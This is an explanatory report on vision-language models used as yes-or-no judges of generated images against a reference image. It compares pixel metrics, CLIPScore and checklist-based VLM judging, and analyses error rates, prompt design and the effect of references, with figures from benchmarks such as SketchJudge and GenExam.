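# Vision-language models as yes-or-no judges of generated images against a reference image

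## Why generated images are graded by another model

An image generator turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Many generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. Others build the picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. For example, a user can show it a drawing of a molecule, ask how many carbon atoms it has, and get a number back. Many papers call VLMs "multimodal LLMs".

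Because a VLM can answer questions about pictures, it can also serve as a judge, a model that grades another model's output. The judge is given a question, a reference image (usually a correct answer) and the candidate image to be graded. It writes out some reasoning and ends with a verdict of yes or no. A generator's pass rate is the share of its images that receive a yes. Published scores often rest on such verdicts. *GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested generators on 1,000 exam-style drawing tasks. With GPT-5, a VLM from OpenAI, as the judge, 70.2% of the images from Google's Nano Banana Pro counted as fully correct.

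Researchers still check automatic graders against human ratings, but these are hard to collect at scale. Lin, Pathak and colleagues, in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, call human evaluation expensive and hard to reproduce, since a second panel of raters may not score as the first did. Cipriano, Zini and colleagues (2026), in *SVG-Score*, needed 12,957 ratings from five annotators, about 2,600 each, to cover 8,671 simple vector drawings. GenExam has 17 generators, 1,000 prompts and about seven questions per prompt, so one person marking everything once would have to give well over 100,000 answers, and each new generator would add about 7,000. Wang and colleagues used five experts, but only for a sample of 250 images.

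### Comparing pixels

If a correct picture already exists, subtracting it from the generated image is the test that needs the least computation. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared difference over all pixels. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts MSE on a logarithmic scale, 10·log₁₀(M²/MSE), where M is the largest possible pixel value, so a higher number means a closer match. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches and averages the results. LPIPS runs both images through a pretrained vision network and measures the distance between their features, so a lower number means a closer match.

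All of these measure resemblance, but a correct drawing need not resemble the reference. *ChatVis* (2025) points out that two slightly misaligned images score badly when compared pixel by pixel, though a person would find them almost the same. A flowchart that runs left to right would also score badly against a reference that runs top to bottom, even if it were correct. *SketchJudge* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in hand-drawn student diagrams, where many tasks have several valid solutions that differ markedly in layout or orientation. The students' wrong answers often looked close to the reference, with one label missing or misplaced.

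The measures can also give a wrong image a good score, which is probably the more dangerous failure because the result looks like success. Wang and colleagues note that one wrong atom makes the whole image of a chemical structure wrong, and one wrong letter changes very few pixels. In *Charts Are Not Images*, Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025) asked four systems to make a single edit to a chart, such as adding a bar, and compared the output with the correctly edited chart. Google's Imagen 4 had the best SSIM (0.77) and the best LPIPS, but it scored lowest on carrying out the instruction, with 1.58 out of 5. OpenAI's GPT-Image scored 3.47 with a lower SSIM of 0.73. A language model gave those instruction scores, and it could be wrong too, but Li and colleagues also compared the text that a character-reading program found in the charts, and Imagen 4 was again last (0.07, against 0.21 to 0.26 for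 the others). *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) makes the general point that a good SSIM or LPIPS score does not guarantee that the right objects, attributes or spatial relations are there.

### Comparing the image with the prompt

CLIPScore avoids the layout problem by dropping the reference image altogether. It builds on CLIP, a pair of networks from OpenAI that learned from 400 million captioned web images to turn a picture and a text into vectors that lie close together when the two match. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, take the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector v and the text's vector c, and rescale it:

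CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 · max(cos(c, v), 0)

CLIPScore was designed to grade captions written for photographs. It agreed with human ratings better than older measures that needed several human-written captions per image, and it could score about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. Researchers then used it to grade images generated from text.

Hessel and colleagues came close to testing how well CLIPScore detects a single wrong detail. They took true captions, swapped one noun phrase ("motorcycle" for "bicycle") and found that the true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time. But that test only compares a right version with a wrong one. Someone grading a single image has no second version to compare it with and needs a cut-off score. A tiny drop in the score doesn't help if the scores of correct images vary by more than that.

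Cipriano and colleagues took 200 vector drawings with captions that mentioned a colour, a quantity and a spatial relation, then falsified one of these details in the caption and left the drawing unchanged. Wrong counts and reversed positions hardly changed the CLIP score, and wrong colours changed it only a little more. Replacing the whole drawing with a few coloured circles lowered the score sharply, which suggests that CLIP scores mainly reflect what a picture is broadly about.

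The usual explanation is that CLIP treats a text as a "bag of words", so it barely distinguishes "a horse eating grass" from "grass eating a horse". *VQAScore* (Lin 2024) attributes this to CLIP's training. CLIP learned to pick the right caption from a batch of unrelated ones, and recognising the main objects is mostly enough for that, so it didn't have to learn word order. Each puzzle in the Winoground benchmark requires matching two captions to two similar pictures. In Lin and colleagues' tests, CLIPScore got 7.8% of the puzzles entirely right, compared with 16.7% for guessing and 85.5% for people.

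CLIPScore is even less reliable for diagrams. Liang and You (2025) found in *DiagramEval* that the score correctly falls when a diagram loses all its connections, but recovers part of the loss when the layout is also switched from vertical to horizontal. CLIP also reads at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the longest GenExam prompt has 173 words, so CLIP would miss more than half of it.

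### From scores to questions

Grading machine-written text had posed much the same problem. Older measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, which works poorly when a good answer can be worded in many ways. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested a strong language model as the grader instead. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers, and so did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes.

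The method gained credibility because GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Both figures leave out ties. With ties counted, they fall to 66% and 63%. Either way, GPT-4 agreed with a random person about as often as another person did, which is a modest standard when people disagree this much. The result also covers only preferences between chatbot answers, not factual questions such as whether a molecule has eight carbon atoms.

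Researchers began using models to grade images at about the same time. TIFA, also from 2023, had a language model break a prompt into small questions ("who is pointing at the child?") and a vision model answer them from the picture. Others asked GPT-4 with vision for a score directly, while Lin and colleagues asked a model one yes-or-no question and used the probability it gave to "Yes" as the score. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes MLLM-as-a-Judge, from 2024, as the first benchmark for multimodal judges, with 4,414 pairs of an image and an instruction. The judges in that benchmark graded written answers about images rather than the images themselves.

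VLM judges are now a common choice for images whose logic matters. *GVR-Coder* (2026), a system that draws document diagrams, uses Gemini 3 Pro as its judge on the grounds that CLIPScore and the older FID often track a diagram's logic poorly. FID also can't grade a single drawing, because it compares the statistics of a batch of generated images with those of a batch of real ones. In GenExam's expert check, the GPT-5 judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the human ratings, compared with 0.16 for CLIPScore.

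A VLM does not fix all of CLIP's problems, though. Cipriano and colleagues repeated their falsified-caption test with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open VLM, as the judge. It detected the errors much more reliably in colour drawings, but in black-and-white ones many of its scores barely changed when the caption gave the wrong count or position.

### Kinds of judge

"VLM judge" can mean several kinds of judge, and we can learn little about one kind from a figure for another. The rest of this report covers judges designed to use a reference image, assess one candidate at a time and answer yes or no, though a judge could be designed differently in each of these respects.

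A reference is useful when there is a right answer to show. A prompt like "A cosy kitchen in autumn" has no right answer, so the judge has to work from the text alone. When there is one, leaving it out can lead the judge to make more mistakes, even if it could have worked out the answer itself. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 wrong solutions to ten maths questions, in two orders, and it accepted them as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and put its solution in the prompt as a reference, the count fell to 3 of 20. The drop is large, though the test had only 20 trials and used text rather than images.

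Grading one image at a time scales well. With 17 generators, it takes 17 grades per prompt, while comparing every pair takes 136 comparisons. Pairwise comparison suits questions of taste and can bring out small differences that separate grades would miss. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise preferences when the judge model changes. For exam-style images, however, pairwise comparison doesn't establish whether the preferred diagram is correct, since both may be wrong.

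A yes-or-no verdict suits cases where one flaw spoils the whole image, and it requires a definite decision. When asked for a score up to 100, models often give something like 90 to most images whether or not they match the prompt, according to Lin. A scale is more useful when nearly every image fails. Under GenExam's all-or-nothing rule, the open generators HiDream-I1-Full and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large both score 0%, and only the version with partial credit separates them (21.2 against 15.9). A grader can also use both. *GVR-Coder* takes a point off a six-point scale for each drawing error and gives a separate 1 or 0 for whether the diagram is faithful to its caption. Another compromise is a checklist of narrow yes-or-no questions about one image, whose answers add up to a score.

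Research on model judges tends to study tasks other than yes-or-no verdicts. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) names three basic settings for testing judges: a score from 1 to 5, a choice between two answers, and a ranking of a batch. None of these is a yes-or-no verdict on one image against a reference, so reassuring figures from that research may not apply to such verdicts.

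### Four outcomes, and what accuracy hides

A yes-or-no verdict can turn out in four ways. The judge may accept a correct image (a true positive) or reject it (a false negative), and it may accept a wrong image (a false positive) or reject it (a true negative). Two error rates follow:

- False positive rate (FPR) = wrong images accepted ÷ all wrong images. This measures leniency.
- False negative rate (FNR) = correct images rejected ÷ all correct images. This measures strictness.

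Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Suppose two judges grade the same 100 images, of which 40 are correct and 60 are wrong.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct images accepted | 36 | 18 |
| Correct images rejected | 4 | 22 |
| Wrong images accepted | 24 | 6 |
| Wrong images rejected | 36 | 54 |
| FPR | 24/60 = 40% | 6/60 = 10% |
| FNR | 4/40 = 10% | 22/40 = 55% |
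| Accuracy | 72% | 72% |
| Pass rate reported | 60% | 24% |

Both judges are 72% accurate. The generator got 40% of its images right, but one judge marks 60% as correct and the other marks 24%. Based on accuracy alone, the two judges would seem interchangeable.

Su and colleagues tested two small open VLMs from 2025, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, as graders of student diagrams. Their accuracies were 53.40% and 53.79%. Gemma tended to accept plausible-looking wrong diagrams, while Qwen rejected many correct ones. A grader that answered no every time would have scored 53.7%, about the same as both models, because 545 of the 1,015 diagrams were wrong.

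Accuracy also depends on the images as well as on the judge. If p is the share of images that are really correct, then

accuracy = p·(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)·(1 − FPR)

If the two invented judges graded a weaker generator, with only 10 correct images in 100, and their error rates stayed the same, the lenient judge's accuracy would drop to 63% and the strict judge's would rise to about 86%. The lenient judge would pass 45% of the images, even though only 10% are correct. Such a low success rate is realistic, since most of the generators in GenExam got less than 15% of their images fully right.

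## What goes into the prompt: question, reference and candidate

A judge's error rates depend on its prompt as well as on the model. When there is a reference, the prompt usually has six parts: a role, the question, the labelled images, a note on what to ignore, a definition of a correct answer, and an output format.

### The SketchJudge benchmark

Su and colleagues test VLMs as graders on SketchJudge, a set of student diagrams with 300 problems and 1,015 answers. Each item contains a question, a clean reference diagram and a student's drawing.

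| Field | Problems | Answers | Questions that include a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 100 | 261 | 98 |
| Physics | 50 | 233 | 49 |
| Charts | 100 | 287 | 0 |
| Flowcharts | 50 | 234 | 0 |

The geometry and physics problems come from past exams and textbooks. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, wrote 15% of the chart problems and 38% of the flowchart problems. For the references, Su and colleagues used official solutions where they could find them, plotted charts from their data with a program, or made diagrams themselves. Three raters checked every question and reference.

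Eighteen people drew the answers, about three quarters of them on paper and the rest with digital tools. Annotators then described what was wrong with each incorrect drawing. Su and colleagues grouped these descriptions into 23 error types, such as a missing step in a flowchart or a reversed arrow in a force diagram.

SketchJudge tests the judging set-up, but people drew all its candidates, so its error rates may not carry over to generated images. Students tend to hand in shaky drawings with one conceptual mistake, whereas a generator can produce a polished drawing with nonsense words or an extra axis. Wang and colleagues found both of these errors in their GenExam images. The drawing medium seems to matter little, since GPT-5 (2025) correctly graded 78.2% of the paper drawings and 79.1% of the digital ones, but people made both kinds.

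Su and colleagues ran their judges in four input configurations. The question either includes a picture or is text only, and the judge either receives the reference or doesn't. A prompt therefore contains one image (the drawing alone) to three (the question's picture, the reference and the drawing). The rest of the wording stays almost the same, so comparing configurations measures the effect of removing the reference.

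### A complete prompt, part by part

One of the chart problems gives a class's average scores in four subjects and asks for a bar chart. Adapted to a generated image and a yes-or-no verdict, a complete prompt for it could read:

> You grade diagrams. Decide whether the candidate image is a correct answer to the task.  
> Task: A class has these average scores: Chinese 85, Math 92, English 78, Science 88. Draw them as a bar chart.  
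> Reference image, which shows one correct chart: (first image)  
> Candidate image to grade: (second image)  
> Ignore colours, fonts, bar widths, the order of the bars and slightly uneven lines.  
> The chart is correct only if it has one bar for each subject and no others, every bar has the right label and reaches its score on the vertical axis, and the axis numbers rise in equal steps.  
> Compare the candidate with the task and the reference in a few sentences. Then write "yes" if it is correct or "no" if it is not, alone on the last line.

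The first line gives the model its role. Su and colleagues tell the model it is an impartial diagram grader in all three versions of their prompt, so we can't tell from their results whether a role makes a difference.

The judge needs the task as well as the reference because a reference has many features that nobody asked for. If the bars in the reference chart are blue, only the task shows that blue is optional.

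A VLM receives text and images as one sequence, and a label just before each image identifies it. Position alone would not identify the student's drawing in SketchJudge, where it can be the first, second or third image depending on the configuration. A mix-up could also go unnoticed, because a judge that graded the reference by mistake would output yes nearly every time and make the generator look good.

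What the judge should ignore depends on how the candidate images were made. Su and colleagues instruct the judge to overlook small distortions because the diagrams are hand-drawn. But the same feature can be harmless in one task and an error in another. If the Science bar ends at 86 instead of 88, that could be slightly careless drawing or a wrong value, and the instruction "ignore minor distortions" doesn't settle which. A numerical tolerance, such as two points either way, would settle it.

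The prompt can define a correct answer loosely or in detail. In the basic SketchJudge prompt, the drawing has to match the reference in structure and meaning but doesn't have to look the same. Su and colleagues also tried a rubric with four conditions: the diagram must include every required element, show the correct spatial and logical relations, carry the right meaning for its subject, and be complete and coherent. They compared the two versions on three judges from 2025.

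| Judge | Prompt | Accuracy | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | basic | 77.7% | 26.3% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | rubric | 77.0% | 28.9% | 18.0% |
| GLM-4.6V | basic | 69.2% | 49.4% | 14.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | rubric | 70.2% | 38.5% | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | basic | 66.4% | 51.1% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | rubric | 67.2% | 48.3% | 19.5% |

The rubric changed accuracy by at most one point, but it considerably changed the kinds of mistakes GLM-4.6V made. The model rejected fewer correct drawings and accepted more wrong ones. The rubric's four conditions apply to any diagram, which may be why they helped so little.

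Su and colleagues require the output to be in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with a true-or-false verdict followed by the number of errors and a list of them. Each error has a type from a fixed list and a description of at most 30 words. This format makes some contradictions easy to catch, such as a "correct" verdict with two errors listed. A few responses still had stray text around the JSON, which Su and colleagues removed with a script, fixing the last few cases by hand.

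A judge can miss an obvious mistake even when the prompt has all these parts. In one student's answer to the bar-chart problem, the marks on the vertical axis were evenly spaced, but the mark for 40 was labeled 50. Qwen2.5-VL-72B called the chart correct and listed no errors, although the prompt's list of error types included breaches of chart conventions. Su and colleagues suggest that the model relied on the even spacing and didn't check the numbers next to the marks. The example prompt above does mention equal steps on the axis, but that condition is easier to think of after seeing the mistake.

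### When the generator starts from a picture

Some tasks give the generator a picture to work on, which adds a third image for the judge to consider. He, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed 27 visual reasoning tasks for video generators in *VGI-Bench* and adapted 16 of them for models that produce a single image. In the maze task, for example, the model receives a picture of a maze and has to draw a valid path from start to goal. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash (2025), receives the input picture, then usually a reference, and then the model's output.

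He and colleagues present the reference as one acceptable answer and add that equivalent solutions count too. Su and colleagues make the stronger claim that theirs is the "canonical solution". If a maze has two routes to the goal, a judge that treats the reference as canonical has some reason to reject the route the reference doesn't show.

An image succeeds in VGI-Bench only if the content that matters for the task is right and everything else stays roughly as it was in the input. A model that finds the path but redraws the whole room around the maze fails. To check that everything else was preserved, the judge must compare the output only with the input, presumably because the reference is just one picture of a solution and may have its own lighting or framing. Comparing backgrounds with the reference could penalize a model for preserving the input.

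He and colleagues then soften both criteria so that an image whose main content is right shouldn't fail for small shifts in background, colour or lighting. The judge therefore has to decide which changes are small, since recolouring the background is a failure but a minor colour change isn't. The human preferences they collected to check their judge were about videos, so they don't show how well it makes this distinction in still images.

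According to this judge, Nano Banana Pro succeeded on 55.0% of the single-image tasks. When an image fails, only the judge's two or three sentences of explanation indicate whether the path was wrong or the background was spoiled. This is a minor problem with two criteria, but when a prompt lists ten requirements, readers can learn very little from a single no about what went wrong, and the judge may not have checked all ten.

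### From one question to a checklist

Wang and colleagues say they use checklists in GenExam because of this second problem. They think a judge with one general instruction often fails to cover everything in the prompt. For a molecule, the requirements may include the number of each kind of atom, the functional groups and the bonds, and for sheet music they include every note.

GenExam's 1,000 prompts cover ten subjects, from chemistry to music, and each comes with a ground-truth image that serves as the reference. Wang and colleagues started with about 40,000 images from exams, textbooks and existing datasets. Automatic filters left 6,500, and three PhD-level annotators reduced these to 1,000. GPT-5 drafted a prompt and a checklist for each image, and the annotators corrected them. This human editing is important because GPT-5 later answered the checklist questions as the judge.

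Each checklist has 3 to 14 yes-or-no questions, 6.9 on average. Wang and colleagues avoided questions that are too broad, such as whether the structure of benzene is correct, and questions that could be split in two. Harder questions have larger weights, and the weights for one image add up to 1. The semantic correctness C of an image is the sum of the weights of the questions answered yes.

A checklist misses errors that its questions don't cover, so GenExam also has three general marks, each from 0 to 2, for spelling (S), logical consistency (L) and readability (R). Logical consistency includes whether labelled coordinates match actual positions, so a mislabelled axis like the one in the student's bar chart could lose marks there even if no question covered it.

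Wang and colleagues combine these into two scores:

- Strict: an image counts as correct only if C = 1 and S = L = R = 2. The strict score is the percentage of images that count as correct.
- Relaxed: 0.7·C + 0.1·(S/2 + L/2 + R/2), averaged over all images and multiplied by 100.

Suppose an image fails one question with a weight of 0.2 and is otherwise perfect. Its relaxed score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.86, or 86 out of 100. Its strict score is 0, as it would be for any failed question, so the weights affect only the relaxed score.

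Nano Banana Pro has a strict score of 70.2% and a relaxed score of 93.0. An image that passes the strict test has a relaxed score of 100, so the 29.8% that failed must have averaged about 77. Most of those failures were near misses, at least according to GPT-5. The two scores can also rank generators differently. ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 is higher than Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 max on the strict score (12.3 to 8.6) but lower on the relaxed one (59.5 to 61.6). Which is better depends on whether a nearly correct diagram is useful. It probably isn't for a textbook figure, but a designer who plans to fix the details by hand may prefer the model that usually gets closer.

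### Questions that depend on other questions

GenExam adds up the scores for its questions as if they were independent, but some questions only make sense if the answer to another is yes. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) accounts for these dependencies in its scoring. It uses 310 long, complicated prompts selected from those people had submitted to a public site for comparing image generators. Gemini 3 Pro split each prompt into about 30 yes-or-no questions and recorded which questions depend on which. The judge gets the prompt, the questions and the candidate, but no reference image.

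Ban and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "A red cat sitting on a blue chair". If the generator draws a red dog on a blue chair instead, a judge that answers the questions one by one might well say yes to "Is the cat red?", because the animal in the picture is red.

| Question | Depends on | Separate questions | Dependent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a cat? | nothing | no | no |
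| Is the cat red? | the cat | yes | no |
| Is there a chair? | nothing | yes | yes |
| Is the chair blue? | the chair | yes | yes |
| Is the cat sitting on the chair? | the cat and the chair | yes | no |
| Score | | 4/5 | 2/5 |

If the answer to the first question is no, Ban and colleagues' rule automatically sets the answers to the two later questions about the cat to no. The image then scores 40% instead of 80%, which seems fairer for a picture without the cat.

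The judge may also answer "irrelevant" if a question doesn't apply to the image or can't be answered from it. Ban and colleagues count this as a no, so a detail hidden behind another object lowers the generator's score as much as a missing one. A person who labelled 1,810 such questions for them answered "irrelevant" to only 37, so the rule probably has little effect on average scores. They also treat a response that contains none of the three permitted words as "irrelevant", so a formatting failure by the judge lowers the generator's score. Su and colleagues repaired such failures instead, which is fairer to the generator but takes more work.

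A judge can answer a long checklist in one call or answer each question in a separate call. For 30 questions, separate calls mean sending the image up to 30 times. Ban and colleagues compared the two methods on their labelled set of 100 images from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The methods gave the same answer 93.8% of the time, and the single call was slightly more accurate for every family of judges. With a single call, Gemini 3 Flash (2025) got 93.0% of the answers right and the open model Qwen3.5-27B (2026) got 91.9%. Always answering yes would have scored about 70%, since most of the requested details were in the images.

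The score also depends on which model writes the questions. When Ban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write the checklists instead of Gemini 3 Pro, the scores of all 11 generators fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but no generator moved by more than one place in the ranking. Checklist scores are therefore more useful for comparing generators on the same list than as standalone figures, such as the 85.5% of questions that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image satisfied.

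It is less clear whether dependencies and tailored questions make a judge more accurate. Ban and colleagues tested them indirectly, by using checklist scores as a reward to train image generators and having Gemini 3 Flash compare the results. The generator trained without dependencies won 45.8% of its comparisons with the one trained on the full method. The generator trained with 15 general questions, the same for every prompt, won 46.6%. Both results favor the full method, as expected, but the differences are small, and they concern the trained generators rather than the correctness of the judge's answers.

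### How errors compound

On the 250 GenExam images that experts also graded, GPT-5 answered 88.5% of the checklist questions correctly. That sounds reassuring for a single question. A strict score, however, needs a whole list of answers. If each answer is right with probability q, and the errors are independent of each other, then all n answers are right with probability qⁿ. For seven questions, about the GenExam average, this gives

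0.885⁷ ≈ 0.43

So the judge would get the whole list right only about 43% of the time. The length of the list makes a large difference:

| Accuracy per question | 3 questions | 7 questions | 14 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.5% (GPT-4o, 2024, on GenExam) | 32% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 88.5% (GPT-5, 2025, on GenExam) | 69% | 43% | 18% |
| 99% (hypothetical) | 97% | 93% | 87% |

To get all seven answers right nine times out of ten, a judge would need to be right on about 98.5% of individual questions.

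The final verdict can still be right when some of the answers are wrong, because one no is enough to reject an image. Leaving aside the three general marks, a correct image with seven questions passes only if the judge answers all seven correctly, which happens in 0.885⁷, or about 43%, of cases. An image with one wrong detail passes only if the judge misses that detail and gets the other six right, which happens in 0.115 × 0.885⁶, or about 5.5%, of cases. Under these assumptions, the strict score rarely passes a bad image but rejects more than half of the good ones.

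That calculation assumes that the judge is equally likely to err on details that are present and details that are absent. Qwen3-VL-32B (2025), an open model that Ban and colleagues also tested, accepted 99% of the details that were present but also about 51% of those that were absent. Even if an image had to pass all seven of the same questions, a judge with those rates and independent errors would accept 93% of correct images and 48% of images with one flaw.

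The assumption of independence also fails, and GenExam's own results show that the simple calculation is wrong. If every answer had an independent 11.5% chance of being wrong, even a perfect generator would score only about 43 on prompts with seven questions, and 69 if every prompt had three, the minimum. Yet GPT-5 gave Nano Banana Pro a strict score of 70.2, which also required full marks for spelling, consistency and readability.

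This may be partly because some images are easier to judge than others. The 88.5% comes from images by GPT-Image-1, an older generator that makes more mistakes. Wang and colleagues also compared the judge with human graders on images from other generators. Its semantic score was off by an average of 0.068 for Nano Banana Pro, 0.10 for GPT-Image-1 and 0.134 for Qwen-Image-2512. Qwen-Image-2512's drawings are often hard to read, and a messy image makes many questions difficult at once.

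Errors that cluster in this way lower a strict score less than errors that are spread out. Suppose a judge answers seven questions about each of ten images and gets 8 of the 70 answers wrong, an accuracy of 89%. Only two images have a fully correct list if the errors fall on eight different images, but eight do if the errors all fall on two. The accuracy per question is the same in both cases, so you can't tell from it how often the judge is right about whole images. Measuring that requires a set of images that people have graded as a whole.

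Some errors bunch together because the questions depend on the same details of the image. A judge that misreads where a ring of carbon atoms closes may get both the atom count and the position of a double bond wrong. Answering all the questions in one call could add to this, since the model generates each answer with its earlier answers in context.

When questions depend on one another, the scoring rule carries an error in one answer over to the questions that depend on it. One of Ban and colleagues' prompts describes the Hindu god Vishnu with eight arms, sitting under a peepal tree, and has 33 questions. When Gemini 3 Flash answered them in separate calls, it found the tree, its green leaves and the sunlight falling through it, but no detail in the bark. When it answered them all in one call, it said there was no peepal tree, so the rule also scored the leaves, the sunlight and the bark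 as no. It also gave a different answer about the number of arms on each side, so the rule scored eight questions about what the hands were holding as no. The rule scored 13 of the 33 questions as no because of an earlier answer, regardless of the judge's own answers to them.

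## What the reference image adds and where it misleads

The judge in the Vishnu example had no reference image, so nothing in its input showed what a peepal tree looks like. A reference can supply that information, but it also changes the task to comparing the candidate with another picture. What a match means then depends on the kind of reference.

| The reference shows | Example | What has to be the same | What may differ |
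|---|---|---|---|
| the only answer | the structure of a molecule | every atom and bond | size, rotation, line style |
| one valid answer | a path through a maze with two routes | it goes from start to goal and crosses no wall | the route |
| a subject | a photo of someone's dog | the individual dog | pose, lighting, background |

For a molecule, the judge can compare the generated image with the reference atom by atom, and any difference in the atoms or bonds is an error. In a maze with two routes, the generated path can differ from the reference and still be correct, so the judge has to check it against the walls. When the reference shows a subject to be placed in a new scene, a perfect match is usually a failure, because the user asked for something different, such as their dog on a beach instead of on the sofa in the reference photo.

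A reference is easily mistaken for the only correct answer when it is one of several. Su and colleagues tell their judges that each reference is the canonical solution, but 93 of the 470 correct drawings in SketchJudge, about a fifth, differ from their reference in structure or method.

### How much a reference improves accuracy

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 (2025) grade the same 250 GenExam images with no reference, with the reference image, with a text description of that image, and with both. GPT-5 also wrote the descriptions.

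| Reference | Checklist answers that were right | Correlation with experts' overall ratings | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.2% | 0.80 | 2.31 cents |
| text description | 87.8% | 0.83 | 2.34 cents |
| image | 88.5% | 0.84 | 2.42 cents |
| both | 88.5% | 0.84 | 2.50 cents |

The sample has roughly 1,700 questions, so GPT-5 got about 40 more right with the reference image than with no reference. The gain is small, but it costs only a tenth of a cent per image. GPT-5 got only about 12 more right with the image than with the description, a difference that could be chance. Wang and colleagues think descriptions do slightly worse because they often leave out spatial details.

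The gains in SketchJudge are larger. Su and colleagues ran 16 VLMs from 2025 on all 1,015 student drawings, with and without the reference. All 16 were more accurate with it, by 6.3 percentage points on average.

| Judge | Without reference | With reference | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.05% | 78.42% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.90% | 77.74% | 10.8 |
| o3 | 68.18% | 74.58% | 6.4 |
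| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.41% | 73.00% | 13.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 60.89% | 69.16% | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 61.28% | 66.40% | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 53.69% | 53.79% | 0.1 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet rises from 11th to 4th of the 16 judges when given the reference image. So a test without references may be a poor guide to which judge to use when references are available.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B judged just one more drawing correctly with the reference than without it. The reference couldn't help much because the model answered no almost regardless of the drawing. It accepted only one drawing with the reference and seems to have accepted none without it.

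A few judges got worse in particular fields when given the reference image. Gemma-3-4B fell from 58.1% to 51.3% on flowcharts, and Qianfan-VL-8B, an open model from Baidu, fell from 50.4% to 45.9% on physics diagrams. Both models are small, and the extra image may have given them more to misread.

### Why the answer helps

Su and colleagues say accuracy drops without a reference because the judge has to solve the problem before it can grade the drawing. To grade a ray diagram, for instance, it has to work out where the rays should go and then read where the student drew them, and it can fail at either step. With a reference, the first step is mostly done, and the judge only has to read and compare two pictures.

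It also helps explain why GPT-5 gained 8.4 points in SketchJudge and only 2.3 in GenExam. A GenExam question such as "Does the molecule contain exactly 8 carbon atoms?" already contains the answer, so the judge has little left to solve. In SketchJudge, the judge has to reach one verdict on the whole drawing from the task alone. GPT-5 also had less room to improve in GenExam, but the reference image still removed a smaller share of its errors there (about 17%, compared with 28% in SketchJudge). The two studies differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

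If a judge's only difficulty were solving the problem, a reference should help least when the task states what to draw. The chart results in SketchJudge fit this fairly well for the strongest judges. The bar-chart task, for example, gives all four scores, so a judge needs little else. With a reference, GPT-5 gained only 4.2 points on charts and o3 lost 0.7.

Flowcharts don't fit this pattern. One task asks for a flowchart of withdrawing cash from an ATM and lists the steps, the two decisions and where each "no" leads, which leaves little to solve. Yet with the reference image, GPT-5 gained 11.5 points on flowcharts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 23.1. Perhaps the reference also shows the judge how strict to be, for example about whether every branch needs a label.

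A reference seems to help less with explaining what is wrong. Su and colleagues scored how well each judge's list of error types overlapped with the annotators' list, on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 4 Scout's verdicts improved by 8.3 points, but its overlap score rose only from 38.3 to 39.7. GPT-5 improved on both, and its overlap score rose from 52.4 to 61.1. These scores cover only the wrong drawings that the judge rejected, so the scores with and without the reference are based on slightly different sets of drawings.

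As with GPT-4 and the maths questions, a reference that the judge writes itself can help. In an example from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Microsoft's small VLM Phi-4-Multimodal compared two candidate descriptions of a photo of a cat on a black laptop. It chose the more detailed one, which wrongly called the laptop silver. When it first wrote its own description, it got the colour right and then chose the other candidate. It had the photo both times, so the reference added no new information. Writing the description probably made it look at the laptop before it read the more detailed candidate. This is only one example, the candidates were text rather than images, and a judge that misreads the photo would write a wrong reference.

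### Correct answers that look different

A reference image helps a judge but may also lead it to reject valid answers that don't resemble the reference. Su and colleagues split the 470 correct drawings, all of which a judge should accept, into 377 that closely follow the reference and 93 that don't. The second group includes geometric constructions that use another method and circuits with a different but equivalent layout.

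| Judge (2025) | Accepted, close to the reference | Accepted, different from the reference | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.59% | 60.22% | 28.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90.45% | 69.89% | 20.6 |
| o3 | 70.82% | 55.91% | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.27% | 63.44% | 12.8 |
| GPT-5 | 81.70% | 74.19% | 7.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 93.10% | 94.62% | −1.5 |

Claude's gap is far too large to be chance. GPT-5's gap might be chance, because the smaller group has only 93 drawings and the margin of error is about 10 points either way. Gemma-3-4B has no real gap because it accepts nearly every drawing, including most of the wrong ones.

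The two groups contain different shares of geometry, physics, charts and flowcharts, but that doesn't explain the gaps. If the close matches had the same mix of fields as the others, GPT-5's gap would be slightly larger, at 9.7 points.

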